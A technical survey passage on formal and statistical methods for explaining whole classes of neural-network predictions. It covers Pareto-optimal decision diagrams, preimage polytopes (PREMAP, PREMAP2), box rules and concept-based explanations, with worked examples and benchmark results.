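|---|---|---|
| 0 | always c1 | 91.1% |
| 1 | c1 if x2 ≤ x1 + x3, else c2 | 92.2% |
| 2 | c1 if x2 ≤ x1 + x3 or x1 ≥ 1, else c2 | 94.9% |

All three are Pareto-optimal. Suppose a single combined score deducts a fixed number of percentage points for each test. The one-test diagram beats "always c1" only if the deduction is less than 1.1 points, and it beats the two-test diagram only if the deduction is more than 2.7. No deduction satisfies both conditions, so such a score never selects the one-test diagram.

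Torfah and colleagues avoid this problem by adding limits on simplicity. After finding a diagram, their algorithm searches separately among simpler and more complex diagrams, and splits those ranges again each time it finds another. It stops when no range can contain another optimal trade-off. If several diagrams have the same two scores, it returns one of them.

One example in the paper is a monitor for an aircraft that taxis using a camera. The monitor is a decision tree with more than 800 nodes that decides when to trust the camera system. The most accurate of three diagrams in the paper agrees with the monitor on 94% of samples and scores 0.71 for simplicity. Another agrees on 90%, scores 0.89, and can be put in one sentence: trust the camera if the aircraft starts within 0.5 metres of the centreline, or within 2.5 metres in the morning. Many users would probably accept a loss of four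 percentage points in accuracy for the simpler rule.

The other two black boxes were neural networks with 600 and 1,000 hidden neurons. The times below are for single solver runs that found a diagram:

| Black box | Samples | Optimal trade-offs | Median time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| theorem-prover predictor | 338 | 4 | 1.1 s | 3.4 s |
| aircraft monitor | 333 | 7 | 5.7 s | 389 s |
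| bank-loan predictor | 365 | 7 | 9.0 s | 388 s |

With 608 samples for the bank-loan predictor, the longest run took 1,299 seconds. The number of optimal trade-offs fell from seven to four, so the sample partly determines which diagrams count as optimal.

The sample sizes come from a statistical guarantee with ε and δ set to 0.05. With a probability of at least 95%, the diagram that is most accurate on the samples has an accuracy on all inputs within five percentage points of the best that any permitted diagram can achieve. Torfah and colleagues point out that even the best permitted diagram may match the black box poorly.

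The calculation also assumes that some permitted diagram matches the black box perfectly. This is unlikely for the aircraft monitor, since the diagrams had at most seven nodes. Without that assumption, the paper's formula requires about 14,000 samples instead of 333. The MaxSAT problem grows in proportion to the number of samples, so it would be about 40 times as large.

### A faster search with a local guarantee

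*Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of the MaxSAT work with a quicker search. Its tool, ALPO, builds decision trees, which are diagrams whose branches never rejoin. ALPO spends half its time on Monte Carlo tree search, which extends partial solutions, completes them at random and concentrates on choices that have led to good results. This phase can stop at any time and return the best trees found so far, but it doesn't show that they are optimal.

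In the remaining time, a SAT solver checks each tree by looking for another that is better on one measure, no worse on the other, and at most slightly better on either. If the solver finds one, ALPO adopts it and repeats the check. If none exists, the tree is locally Pareto-optimal.

Joshi and colleagues compared ALPO with the 2021 tool, which they restricted to trees, and gave both the same time limit. They measured the gain in speed by what each tool had produced when time ran out:

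| Benchmark | 2021 tool, 20 minutes | ALPO, 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| aircraft monitor and balance scale | all 12 optimal trade-offs | 8 of the 12 from the quick search alone |
| car evaluation | nothing | at least 4 trees, 2 of them locally optimal |
| yeast | nothing | at least 4 trees, 2 of them locally optimal |

With a limit of five minutes, the 2021 tool still handled the aircraft monitor but found only one optimal tree for the balance-scale data and none for the other benchmarks. ALPO returned several locally optimal trees, though fewer than in 20 minutes. The networks behind the car and yeast benchmarks had only 28 hidden neurons, but the 2021 tool failed on them because they had too many features. Cars had six and yeast had eight, compared with three or four for the benchmarks it completed.

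The local check is useful for small improvements. On the aircraft monitor, it found an equally simple tree that raised agreement with the samples from 91.6% to 91.8%, a difference of about one sample. But the check covers only trees that get up to ten more samples right, so a locally optimal tree can still be much worse than the best one.

The statistical tolerance is also wide. Joshi and colleagues were more realistic in not assuming that some tree matches the black box perfectly, but they set ε to 0.25, so the guarantee allows a tree's accuracy on all inputs to differ from its accuracy on the samples by up to 25 percentage points.

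### All inputs, most inputs or the given samples

The guarantees differ most for rare exceptions, like the small wedge of c2 inputs that satisfy x1 + x3 ≥ 3. A solver finds such exceptions, whereas pacX can miss them and still meet its guarantee. A mimic program accounts for them only if a recorded input reveals them.

| Method | Inputs that the guarantee covers | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
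| loop with a solver | all permitted inputs | the formula is sufficient, or exact if it also passes the coverage query |
| Neider and Ghosh, if the loop ends | most inputs from a chosen distribution | probably wrong for less than a share ε |
| Bjørner and colleagues | the given samples | matches every prediction |
| Torfah and colleagues | the given samples | no permitted diagram is better on one measure without being worse on the other |
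| Joshi and colleagues | the given samples | no permitted tree is slightly better |

The two Pareto methods also give statistical guarantees for inputs beyond the samples. These guarantees compare a diagram or tree with others of its kind, or limit the error in its measured accuracy, but they don't establish that it is a sufficient or necessary condition.

The weaker guarantees apply to more models, because random tests need only the network's outputs and work for a network of any size. A user who has the weights can combine the approaches by synthesising a short formula from samples and then running the separation and coverage queries on it. None of these four papers does this for its neural networks, so none of the formulas they report for those networks has been proved to describe a class.

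## Polytopes inside and around a class, 2023 to 2025

The synthesis loops propose a formula and then test it. One can also calculate a formula directly from the network, starting from the condition that the network outputs a given class and working back through the layers to linear inequalities over the inputs. Each step preserves correctness, so the result needs no separate check by a solver.

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that a function maps into it. The class region of c is the preimage, within the permitted domain, of all outputs for which class c wins. Calculating this region exactly is rarely practical. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic formula.

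*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) approximates the class's region from inside. The under-approximation contains only members of the class, so lying in it is a sufficient condition for membership. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to over-approximations, which contain every member of the class and so give necessary conditions.

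An input inside the inner approximation certainly belongs to the class, and an input outside the outer approximation certainly doesn't. Only inputs between the two are undecided. The inner volume divided by the outer volume is a lower bound on both the inner formula's coverage and the outer formula's separation, even when the size of the class region is unknown. An inner formula alone gives no such bound, because a small polytope could cover nearly all of a small class region or very little of a large one.

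### From the output back to the inputs

The method replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one above it and one below, unless the neuron is always active or always inactive. In the small three-input network, only h2 needs them, because its sum s2 ranges from −8 to 4. The upper line is the same limit as in the relaxed solver check, and the lower one is new:

- upper line: h2 ≤ (s2 + 8)/3
- lower line: h2 ≥ αs2, where α can be any number from 0 to 1

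The network predicts c1 when o1 = h1 − 4h2 is at least 0. For an inner polytope, we need a lower bound on o1. Since h2 counts negatively, that means using its upper line:

o1 ≥ 2x1 + x3 − 4(s2 + 8)/3 = (10x1 + 7x3 − 4x2 − 32)/3

If the right-hand side is at least 0, then so is o1. The inner polytope is therefore the part of the cube where **10x1 + 7x3 − 4x2 ≥ 32**. This condition is sufficient for c1, but it covers only 38.9% of the class, while the simpler condition x1 + x3 ≥ 4 covers 54.9%. For example, it misses the class member (1, 1, 3), where the left side is 27.

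The outer polytope needs an upper bound on o1, and so the lower line for h2. The result depends on α:

| α | Outer condition for c1 | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2x1 + x3 ≥ 0 (the whole cube) | 91.1% |
| 1/2 | 4x1 + 3x3 ≥ 2x2 | 96.5% |
| 1 | 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2 | 100% |

With α = 1, the outer polytope happens to match the exact rule. The lower bound h2 ≥ s2 is too low wherever s2 is negative, but every input there belongs to c1 and satisfies the polytope's inequality anyway.

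A poor choice of α can make the outer condition useless. *DeepPoly*, an earlier verification method, uses α = 0 or α = 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines (*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, 2026). For h2 the areas are 24 and 48, so this rule would give α = 0, and the outer condition would be the whole cube. PREMAP instead adjusts the slopes to improve the volume of the polytope.

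PREMAP estimates the polytope's volume by drawing random inputs and counting how many fall inside. A tiny change in α usually leaves this count the same, so the count provides no useful gradient for adjusting α. PREMAP therefore replaces it with a smooth score that rises as an input moves further inside the polytope, and adjusts α by gradient descent. The bounds are valid for every α between 0 and 1, so a bad volume estimate can make the polytope loose but cannot make it incorrect.

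In a deeper network, the calculation repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the inputs remain. With more than two classes, it derives one inequality for each rival class and joins them with "and".

### Splitting where the gap is largest

A single polytope is rarely a close fit, so PREMAP divides the domain and repeats the calculation on the parts:

1. Calculate one polytope for the whole domain.
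2. Use random samples to estimate how far the polytope in each region differs in volume from the class, and pick the region with the largest gap.
3. Cut this region in two, either by halving the range of one input or by separating the inputs that activate a chosen neuron from those that don't.
4. Calculate a new polytope for each part, and return to step 2 until the union reaches the target volume or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

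The result is a disjoint union of polytopes, so their volumes can be added. Zhang and colleagues prove that, without random optimisation of the slopes, a split never reduces the volume of the inner union. A user can stop the program at any time and still have a valid sufficient condition.

The table gives the effect of each possible first cut on the inner approximation of c1:

| First cut | Coverage |
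|---|---|
| none | 38.9% |
| x2 at 2 | 57.1% |
| x3 at 2 | 58.2% |
| x1 at 2 | 60.1% |
| h2 active or inactive | 100% |

Cutting an input helps because it narrows the range of s2. When x1 is at least 2, s2 cannot exceed 2, so the upper line for h2 is lower and the polytope becomes 14x1 + 9x3 − 4x2 ≥ 32. When x1 is at most 2, the polytope is 18x1 + 13x3 − 8x2 ≥ 48. A program that tries all three inputs and keeps the best would cut x1. It would then work on the half where x1 is at most 2, because the polytope there misses a volume of 20.8, compared with 2.5 in the other half.

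Splitting on h2 removes the approximation altogether, because each part is one of the two cases behind the exact rule. The union is then

x2 ≤ x1 + x3, **or** x2 > x1 + x3 and 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2,

which is an exact explanation of c1. For neurons beyond the first layer, PREMAP uses linear bounds on the neuron's sum to separate the two parts.

Cutting inputs sometimes works better than splitting neurons, because one cut through an input can fix the state of many neurons at once, whereas a neuron split is only sure to fix one. For a small input region of Dubinsrejoin, a task in which one aircraft must rejoin another in formation, Zhang and colleagues covered 94.5% of the class with two polytopes by cutting inputs. Splitting neurons took 226 polytopes to cover 75%. But cutting inputs becomes too slow with hundreds of pixels, so PREMAP splits neurons in those cases.

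### From parking spaces to traffic signs

Exact methods were slow even on tiny networks. One network in the PREMAP experiments has 20 hidden neurons and classifies points in a square by which of four parking lots they belong to. An exact method from 2020 took 53 minutes per class and produced 13 polytopes on average, while PREMAP took about a second and covered 94.5% of each class with four polytopes. On the VCAS networks, which have 21 hidden neurons and issue advisories to help pilots avoid vertical collisions, the exact method took 106 minutes and produced 131 polytopes.

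These were PREMAP's results in 2024, using input cuts. For the last three tasks, they are for the largest input region tested:

| Task | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Inner polytopes | Coverage | Time | Outer polytopes | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| parking | 2 | 20 | 4 | 94.5% | 1 s | 4 | 93% |
| VCAS | 4 | 21 | 15 | 90.8% | 11 s | 1 | 96% |
| Cartpole | 4 | 128 | 66 | 75.5% | 31 s | 22 | 80% |
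| Lunarlander | 8 | 128 | 97 | 75.1% | 76 s | 90 | 80% |
| Dubinsrejoin | 8 | 512 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s | 43 | 80% |

In Cartpole the network balances a pole on a cart, and in Lunarlander it lands a spacecraft. Coverage is lower in these tasks partly because the target was set at 75% instead of 90%. A year earlier, the 2023 version had failed on Dubinsrejoin, stopping at 57.6% coverage after 21 minutes and 1,002 polytopes.

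Only the parking results describe a class over the network's whole domain. The VCAS experiment fixes the other aircraft's climb rate, which is one of the four inputs. The last three tasks restrict the inputs to a chosen box. In Cartpole, for instance, the box includes only states where the pole leans to one side and the cart moves in one direction.

The outer percentages also need careful interpretation. Zhang and colleagues accept an outer approximation for the first two tasks once its volume is at most 1.1 times that of the class. For c1 in the small network, the whole cube is only 1.098 times as large as the class, so a necessary condition that excludes nothing would meet this target.

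The image experiments cover even less of the domain, only the neighbourhood of one image. They used a digit classifier with 784 inputs and six hidden layers of 100 neurons each. When each pixel could change by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, the 2023 version covered 75% of the correctly classified inputs with 522 polytopes. At 0.09, it covered only 16.5% with 733 polytopes. Zhang and colleagues later used adjustable weights called Lagrange multipliers to let each neuron split tighten the bounds throughout the network. This raised coverage at 0.09 to 75.1%, with 563 polytopes.

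At a smaller limit of 0.04, the verifier α,β-CROWN ran for more than four minutes and returned "unknown" on whether every input in the neighbourhood gets the right label. PREMAP covered 100% of the neighbourhood with two polytopes in three seconds, but it measured that coverage by sampling, so its result doesn't prove that every input gets the right label either.

### Faster splits and looser guarantees

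*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, a tool that improves how the method chooses neurons to split. The older tool chooses the neuron that divides the samples most evenly, while PREMAP2 mainly chooses neurons with loose linear bounds. It measures looseness partly by the height of the upper line above the true value when the neuron's sum is zero, which is 8/3 for h2. PREMAP2 also draws new samples when a region has too few, and skips heavy computation on branches where the samples suggest no improvement is possible.

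The main test used photographs of traffic signs with a small rectangular patch whose pixels could take any colour. On an ordinary feed-forward network, PREMAP2 reached 90% coverage within ten minutes in 85% of cases, compared with 50% for PREMAP. On a convolutional network, a type designed for images, the figures were 70% and 36%. This is a substantial advance, since that network's first layer alone has 28,800 neurons, but each case covers only one image and one patch.

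On the control tasks, the gains look even larger when both tools have to split neurons. PREMAP covered 26.6% of Cartpole in ten minutes, while PREMAP2 covered 77.6% in 21 seconds. But this restriction puts PREMAP at a disadvantage, and Björklund and colleagues acknowledge that cutting inputs might suit some of these tasks better. With input cuts, PREMAP had already covered 75.5% of Cartpole in 31 seconds. On the smallest Dubinsrejoin region in the 2024 experiments, it had covered 75.1% in about three minutes, while PREMAP2 reached only 46.5% in ten. The machines differed, so these times are only roughly comparable, but PREMAP2 doesn't seem to replace input cuts when there are few inputs.

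Marzari and colleagues give up proof to get fewer pieces. Their tool, RF-ProVe, labels 20,000 random inputs with the network's predictions and trains many small decision trees on them. Each branch that contains only members of the class becomes a candidate box, with one range per input. RF-ProVe then tests the box on random inputs and keeps it only if they all belong to the class. To show with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of a box belongs to the class, it needs

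n = ln 0.001 / ln 0.995 ≈ 1,379 inputs.

The box x1 ≥ 2 in the small network meets the 99.5% standard for c1, because only one in 360 of its inputs is in c2. But it is not a sufficient condition, and a solver would reject it. The confidence level applies to each box separately, so the chance of at least one bad box grows as RF-ProVe tests more boxes.

The looser standard does make the formulas shorter:

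| Task | PREMAP: pieces | PREMAP: coverage | RF-ProVe: pieces | RF-ProVe: coverage | RF-ProVe: inputs from other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 66 | 75.5% | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Lunarlander | 97 | 75.1% | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% |
| Dubinsrejoin | 1,002 | 78.7% | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% |

On Dubinsrejoin, RF-ProVe took 66 seconds and PREMAP took 11 minutes without reaching the 90% target. Only the PREMAP columns are relevant to a user who needs every input that satisfies the formula to belong to the class.

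### Can a person read a union of polytopes?

A single polytope can be fairly easy to read when there are only two inputs. In the parking task, the first lot is the square where x1 and x2 are both at most 1. PREMAP's first outer polytope for the corresponding class requires 12.23x1 + x2 ≤ 15.18, 0.01x1 + x2 ≤ 1.18 and 1.06x1 + x2 ≤ 2.24. A reader can work out that both coordinates must be below about 1.2, which describes the class fairly well.

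The inner approximation for Dubinsrejoin has 677 polytopes, each with six inequalities over eight inputs. That is more than 4,000 inequalities, not counting the limits of the boxes. Marzari and colleagues argue that compact sets of boxes are easier to interpret. This is surely right as a comparison, but 136 boxes with eight ranges each still make over 1,000 ranges, and the paper doesn't test whether people can use them. The paper leaves out image classifiers partly because boxes of pixel values have no clear meaning.

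Besides being long, these explanations can mislead readers. PREMAP makes its cuts where its bounds are loose, so a piece need not represent a separate reason why inputs belong to the class. In the small network, splitting on h2 produces two pieces for c1, although one inequality describes the whole class. The number of pieces also depends on the tool. For the same range of pole speeds in Cartpole, the 2023 version needed 32 polytopes and the 2024 version needed 66, at nearly the same coverage.

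Björklund and colleagues make their results easier to read by showing volumes instead of polytopes. They place a patch at each position on an image and estimate what share of all possible patches would leave the prediction unchanged. Positions with a low share matter most to the prediction. In a test on images that combined one traffic sign with three unrelated pictures, every highlighted position was on the sign, but in about a fifth of cases the method found no patch that changed the prediction. The resulting map explains a single image, and because its shares come from random samples, it could be drawn without any polytopes.

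### Measuring a class instead of describing it

Polytopes are more useful to software than to human readers. Their main application is quantitative verification, which checks whether at least a given share of the inputs in some region belongs to a class. An inner approximation can prove that the share is met, but an outer one can't.

In one test, the region contained situations where the pilot's aircraft is climbing and the other aircraft is below and descending. The correct advice is "clear of conflict". PREMAP found in under six seconds that the network gives this advice in at least 90% of the region, using six polytopes that cover 90.8%. An ordinary verifier would report only whether the advice is correct everywhere.

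The strength of this answer depends on how the program measures volume. The 2023 version uses samples to estimate when the inner approximation is large enough, then calculates the volume exactly before returning "yes". The algorithm printed in *PREMAP* accepts the sampled estimate. PREMAP2 adds confidence intervals. Its polytopes are proved, but the share they fill is still a statistical estimate. If the network has only ReLU neurons, the program can also prove a "no" by splitting every neuron, which makes the union exact.

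Some applications need both an inner and an outer approximation of a class. Björklund and colleagues applied PREMAP2 to a two-input network trained to separate normal data from outliers. The inner approximation of the normal class certifies inputs inside it as normal, and the outer approximation certifies inputs outside it as outliers. An earlier tool, INVPROP, computed only an outer approximation for this task, so it could certify outliers but not normal inputs. PREMAP2 computed each approximation in less than seven seconds.

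They also compared how often a small income classifier predicts a high income for women and for men. Here they weighted the samples by a model of the population. The bounds were:

| Group | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| women | 51.1% | 53.2% |
| men | 66.9% | 68.5% |

The gap must therefore be between 13.7 and 17.4 percentage points. Björklund and colleagues conclude that the network exceeds their fairness threshold of 0.15. If the threshold applies to the difference between the two rates, as they describe it for a smaller network, these bounds don't establish whether the network exceeds it, because 15 points is within the range. They do prove a gap of at least 13.7 points, subject to sampling error.

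More recently, *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses preimages to train networks that are meant to certify that a control system is safe. A standard attack finds individual inputs where such a certificate fails. Approximating the preimage of the failures finds whole regions of these inputs, with a coverage of 95% in a toy example. The training procedure can then correct the network across those regions.

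## Class rules assembled from explanations of single inputs, 2025 to 2026

Tools for explaining single predictions already exist, so a shortcut to a class-level explanation is to explain many members of the class and combine the results. Only some ways of combining them preserve correctness.

Joining sufficient conditions with "or" always gives another sufficient condition, as with prime implicants. Adding more conditions never lowers coverage, which can reach 100% when the features have finitely many values.

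### Joining proved boxes

An abductive explanation usually has no volume in a continuous domain, so *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) widens each of the explanation's values into a range. For each feature in turn, its Onestep method uses a MILP solver to find the nearest value at which the prediction could change, and ends the range just short of that value.

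For the input (1, 1, 3), the small network's prediction has the explanation x1 = 1 and x3 = 3. With x3 fixed at 3, the class is certain to be c1 if 6x1 + 15 ≥ 16, so x1 can fall to 1/6. That leaves no slack, so x3 cannot go below 3. The resulting box covers 26.3% of c1. Widening x3 first would have given x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 2, which covers 41.2%.

A variant called Twostep reduces this dependence on order by widening every feature partway before widening any of them fully. If it first widens each feature halfway, starting with x1, it gets x1 ≥ 0.375 and x3 ≥ 2.75, with 31.1% coverage.

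Onestep gives these boxes for three members of c1:

| Input | Abductive explanation | Box |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 3) | x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 | x1 ≥ 1/6 and x3 ≥ 3 |
| (2, 3, 0) | x1 = 2 and x2 = 3 | x1 ≥ 2 and x2 ≤ 3 |
| (0, 0, 0) | x2 = 0 | x2 = 0 |

The boxes, joined with "or", form a sufficient condition that covers 57.2% of c1. A single larger box would be shorter but wrong, because even the smallest box around the first two, x1 ≥ 1/6, admits the c2 input (1, 4, 0). More boxes can bring coverage close to 100% but can never match the sloping boundary of c1 exactly. Explanations extracted from a solver's proof avoid this limit because they can have sloping sides.

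The boxes shrink quickly as features are added. On a blood-donation dataset with four features, the average Twostep box for a neural network contained about 160 instances. For networks trained on wine, breast-cancer and radar data, with 13 to 34 features, the average was between 1.00 and 1.07 instances, including the one the box was built to explain. An "or" that covered the 351 radar instances would therefore be correct but too long to be readable, because it would need almost as many boxes as there are instances.

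### Pooling important features

Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar (2025), in *Extending XReason*, get a much shorter result by pooling features instead of joining conditions. XReason is a tool that uses a SAT solver to explain single predictions of boosted trees, which are classifiers that add up the outputs of many decision trees. The extended version, XReason+, builds a class-level explanation as follows:

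1. Find a formal explanation for every training instance that the model assigns to the class.
2. Pool all the features that appear in these explanations.
3. For each pooled feature, collect its values across the instances and use clustering to choose a typical interval.

A solver has proved each explanation from step 1, but these proofs don't apply to the intervals. For the three c1 inputs above, the pool contains all three features. If each interval runs from the lowest value to the highest, x1 ranges from 0 to 2, and x2 and x3 each range from 0 to 3.

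Jemaa and colleagues don't say how to combine such intervals into one formula, and the two obvious ways, joining them with "and" or with "or", both fail. Either formula is true of (0, 3, 0), which belongs to c2, and false of (4, 4, 4), which belongs to c1, so it is neither sufficient nor necessary for c1.

The list does guarantee that the prediction stays the same when all the pooled features keep the values they have in one of the training instances, because adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. This guarantee does not cover other combinations of values, even when each value lies inside its interval.

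*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) describes a more informative way to judge a list of features. The listed features divide the input space into regions, one for each combination of their values, and the list scores well if the model classifies inputs consistently within each region. In the small network, x1 and x3 determine the class for 73.3% of their possible combinations, and for the rest the class depends on x2.

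Jemaa and colleagues evaluated their class-level explanations only indirectly, by using them to detect manipulated inputs. Their model used 18 features to classify network traffic as normal or an attack. They slightly altered each of 8,853 test samples, which changed the model's prediction for 2,821. XReason+ then explained each altered sample and counted how many of its important features were missing from the pooled list or outside their intervals. This identified 61% of the successful alterations. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for unaltered traffic, so it is hard to tell how good the detector is. It also doesn't measure the coverage or separation of the intervals.

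Merging explanations can lose the guarantee even when the result is a proper formula. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) starts with exact explanations for individual nodes in a graph, such as papers in a citation network. It replaces the specific nodes in these explanations with conditions on features at a given distance, then fits a shallow decision tree for each class, whose paths become the class rules. The paper measures the rules' fidelity, or how often they agree with the model, but does not prove them correct.

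### Choosing a small set of boxes

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, also give up proof, but they test the resulting formulas thoroughly. Their method, CFIRE, works with any tool that marks the important features of a single prediction. It builds the rule for a class in four steps:

1. Mark the important features of each sample that the network assigns to the class.
2. Find sets of features that are important together in at least 1% of these samples. Keep only the closed sets, to which no feature can be added without losing some of the samples.
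3. For each set, draw the smallest box around its samples, using only the features in the set. If the box also contains samples from other classes, use a decision tree to split it.
4. Choose boxes greedily, each time taking the one that covers the most samples not yet covered. Join the chosen boxes with "or".

Keeping only closed sets reduces duplication. If x3 is important only together with x1, the set {x3} adds nothing to {x1, x3}. In the paper's example, this leaves seven of the 19 frequent sets. Step 4 chooses greedily, a standard shortcut for the set cover problem, because finding the smallest selection is NP-hard.

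A rule can fit every sample and still misclassify other inputs, as happens with the small network. Suppose the samples are the three c1 inputs in the table above and the c2 input (0, 4, 3), and the abductive explanations supply the important features. One closed set is {x2}, which comes from (0, 0, 0) and (2, 3, 0), and its box is 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 3. This box contains all three c1 samples and excludes the c2 sample, so the greedy step chooses it and stops. The resulting rule, "x2 ≤ 3", is very easy to read, but on the whole cube its coverage is 78.2% and its separation is 95.0%, so it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

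More samples would help, and CFIRE had between 36 and 1,975 of them in the experiments. Müller and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of 14 datasets and compared the rules with the networks' predictions on new data. They report precision, which is how often the rules are right when one applies, and F1, which also penalises inputs that no rule covers. These are averages for seven of the datasets, with an unlimited version of Anchors for comparison:

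| Dataset | Features | Classes | CFIRE: boxes | CFIRE: precision | CFIRE: F1 | Anchors: rules | Anchors: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood donation | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 6 | 0.90 |
| credit | 23 | 2 | 14 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 68 | 0.89 |
| breast cancer | 30 | 2 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 13 | 0.93 |
| spam | 57 | 2 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 22 | 0.76 |
| wine | 13 | 3 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 10 | 0.87 |
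| vehicles | 18 | 4 | 19 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 37 | 0.61 |
| beans | 16 | 7 | 35 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 64 | 0.87 |

The numbers of boxes and rules are totals for all classes. Three boxes for a network with 30 inputs is far fewer than the hundreds of proved boxes that the breast-cancer data would need. The trade-off is that about one prediction in twelve is wrong where a rule applies.

The paper doesn't tabulate coverage separately, but a gap between precision and F1 indicates that the rules miss inputs. The gap is at most 0.04 on the two-class datasets and reaches 0.19 on wine. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that coverage could be improved on datasets with more than two classes.

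Müller and colleagues also compared CFIRE with CEGA, an earlier method that combines local explanations in a similar way but limits each rule to three features. The rules leave all other features unrestricted, and Müller and colleagues conclude that the boxes are too general. On the seven two-class datasets, CEGA's F1 was between 0.09 and 0.57, while CFIRE's was between 0.75 and 0.96.

Overly general rules explain only part of this gap. Such rules should have low precision, and CEGA's precision was only 0.58 on the radar data and 0.63 on breast cancer. But on spam its precision was 0.85 and its F1 only 0.29, which suggests that its rules missed most of the inputs.

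CFIRE's rules for different classes can overlap. For one blood-donation network, the rule for "did not donate" was an amount between 250 and 4,250, and the rule for "donated" was an amount between 1,250 and 8,500 and a recency between 1 and 4. A person with an amount of 3,000 and a recency of 3 satisfies both, so at least one of the rules is not sufficient for its class. When rules conflict, CFIRE chooses the class whose box was more accurate on the samples.

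The rules also depend heavily on the tool that marks the important features. CFIRE explained the same iris classifier twice, using LIME and then Integrated Gradients, which scores features by following the network's gradients. With LIME, the rule for the species setosa required a short, narrow petal, while with Integrated Gradients it required a sepal width in any of three ranges. Both sets of rules had a precision of about 0.94, so precision does not show which explanation better reflects the network. Jemaa and colleagues found a related problem in their traffic classifier, where SHAP's and LIME's feature rankings had average correlations of only 0.14 and 0.18 with the formal explanations.

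### Concepts shared by a set of images

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) explains image classifiers using concepts such as "forest" or "harbour" instead of pixels. A concept-based abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that keeps the prediction the same no matter which other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction.

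Erasure changes the vector that represents the image inside the network before the final classification step. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the vector space. Canizales and colleagues find these directions by giving captions that mention each concept to CLIP, and use linear maps to translate between CLIP's representations and the classifier's.

The comparison covers three erasure methods. LEACE changes the representation as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from detecting the concept. SPLiCE rewrites the representation as a sum of a few concepts and leaves out the unwanted ones. The new method, Ortho, removes the erased concepts and keeps the scores of all other concepts.

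Suppose an image's representation is (2, 1), and two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The image scores 2 on both. Subtracting the second concept gives (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0 on that concept but also lowers the score on the first to 0.8. Ortho gives (2, −1.5), which scores 0 on the second concept and still scores 2 on the first.

With 200 concepts, there are 2²⁰⁰ combinations to erase, too many to test. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the original prediction. They can then check an abductive explanation with a single run in which every concept outside it is erased. They support this assumption with experiments but don't prove it, so the guarantee depends on the assumption being true. The guarantee also covers only erasures from one image's representation, and another image of a forest may get a different prediction.

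To explain a behaviour, such as "correctly classifies deer" or "mistakes trucks for cars", the method collects explanations from all the images on which the network behaves that way. It then tests each explanation on every other image in the set, shrinks it where possible, and counts how many images it explains. For one network's correctly classified cars, this raised the average number of abductive explanations per image from about 43 to 548.

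A greedy search then picks a few explanations that together account for as many images as possible. For each of the four behaviours in the main results, five or fewer explanations covered every image under at least one erasure method. Explanations with one or two concepts generally applied to more images than longer ones. The most frequent explanations tended to recur when the researchers split the images into two groups. An image with hundreds of valid explanations is likely to share some of them with other images, which makes full coverage less surprising.

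These coverage figures describe a chosen set of images and don't measure how many images of other classes share the same explanation. When Canizales and colleagues mixed images from several behaviours, each explanation applied to a smaller proportion of the images, which is indirect evidence that the explanations separate the behaviours.

The explanations may be most useful for finding mistakes. "Fairy" and "coal" were among the most common explanations for satellite images that CLIP correctly classified as annual crops, and one common explanation for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". Such concepts could reveal spurious reasoning in the classifier, but they could also come from errors in the concept directions or the maps between the two models.

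### Scoring regions for sufficiency and necessity

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, skip the local explanations and learn one region for the whole behaviour, using a statistical score in place of the two logical conditions. Their method, SNRE, looks for an input region A and an output region B, such as "the predicted probability is at least 0.8". The score is the product of two shares:

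PNS(A, B) = P(output in B, for inputs in A) × P(output not in B, for inputs outside A)

PNS stands for "probability of necessity and sufficiency", a measure from the study of causation. Here the cause is the network's input and the effect is its output, so the score does not measure causes in the outside world. SNRE estimates both shares from data.

If B means "the network predicts the class", the first share is the separation of A. The second share reaches 100% when A covers the class completely, apart from sets with no volume, but below that level it can differ greatly from coverage. These are the values for class c1 of the small network, with inputs spread evenly over the cube:

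| Region A | Coverage | First share | Second share | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x3 ≥ 4 | 54.9% | 100% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| x2 ≤ x1 + x3 | 91.5% | 100% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| 3(x1 + x3) ≥ 2x2 | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 98.4% |
| 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For a rare class, PNS can be high even when coverage is almost zero. The box x1 ≤ 0.1, x2 ≥ 3.9 and x3 ≤ 0.1 contains less than 0.02% of c2, but its PNS for c2 is 91.1% because it lies entirely within c2 and most inputs outside it belong to c1.

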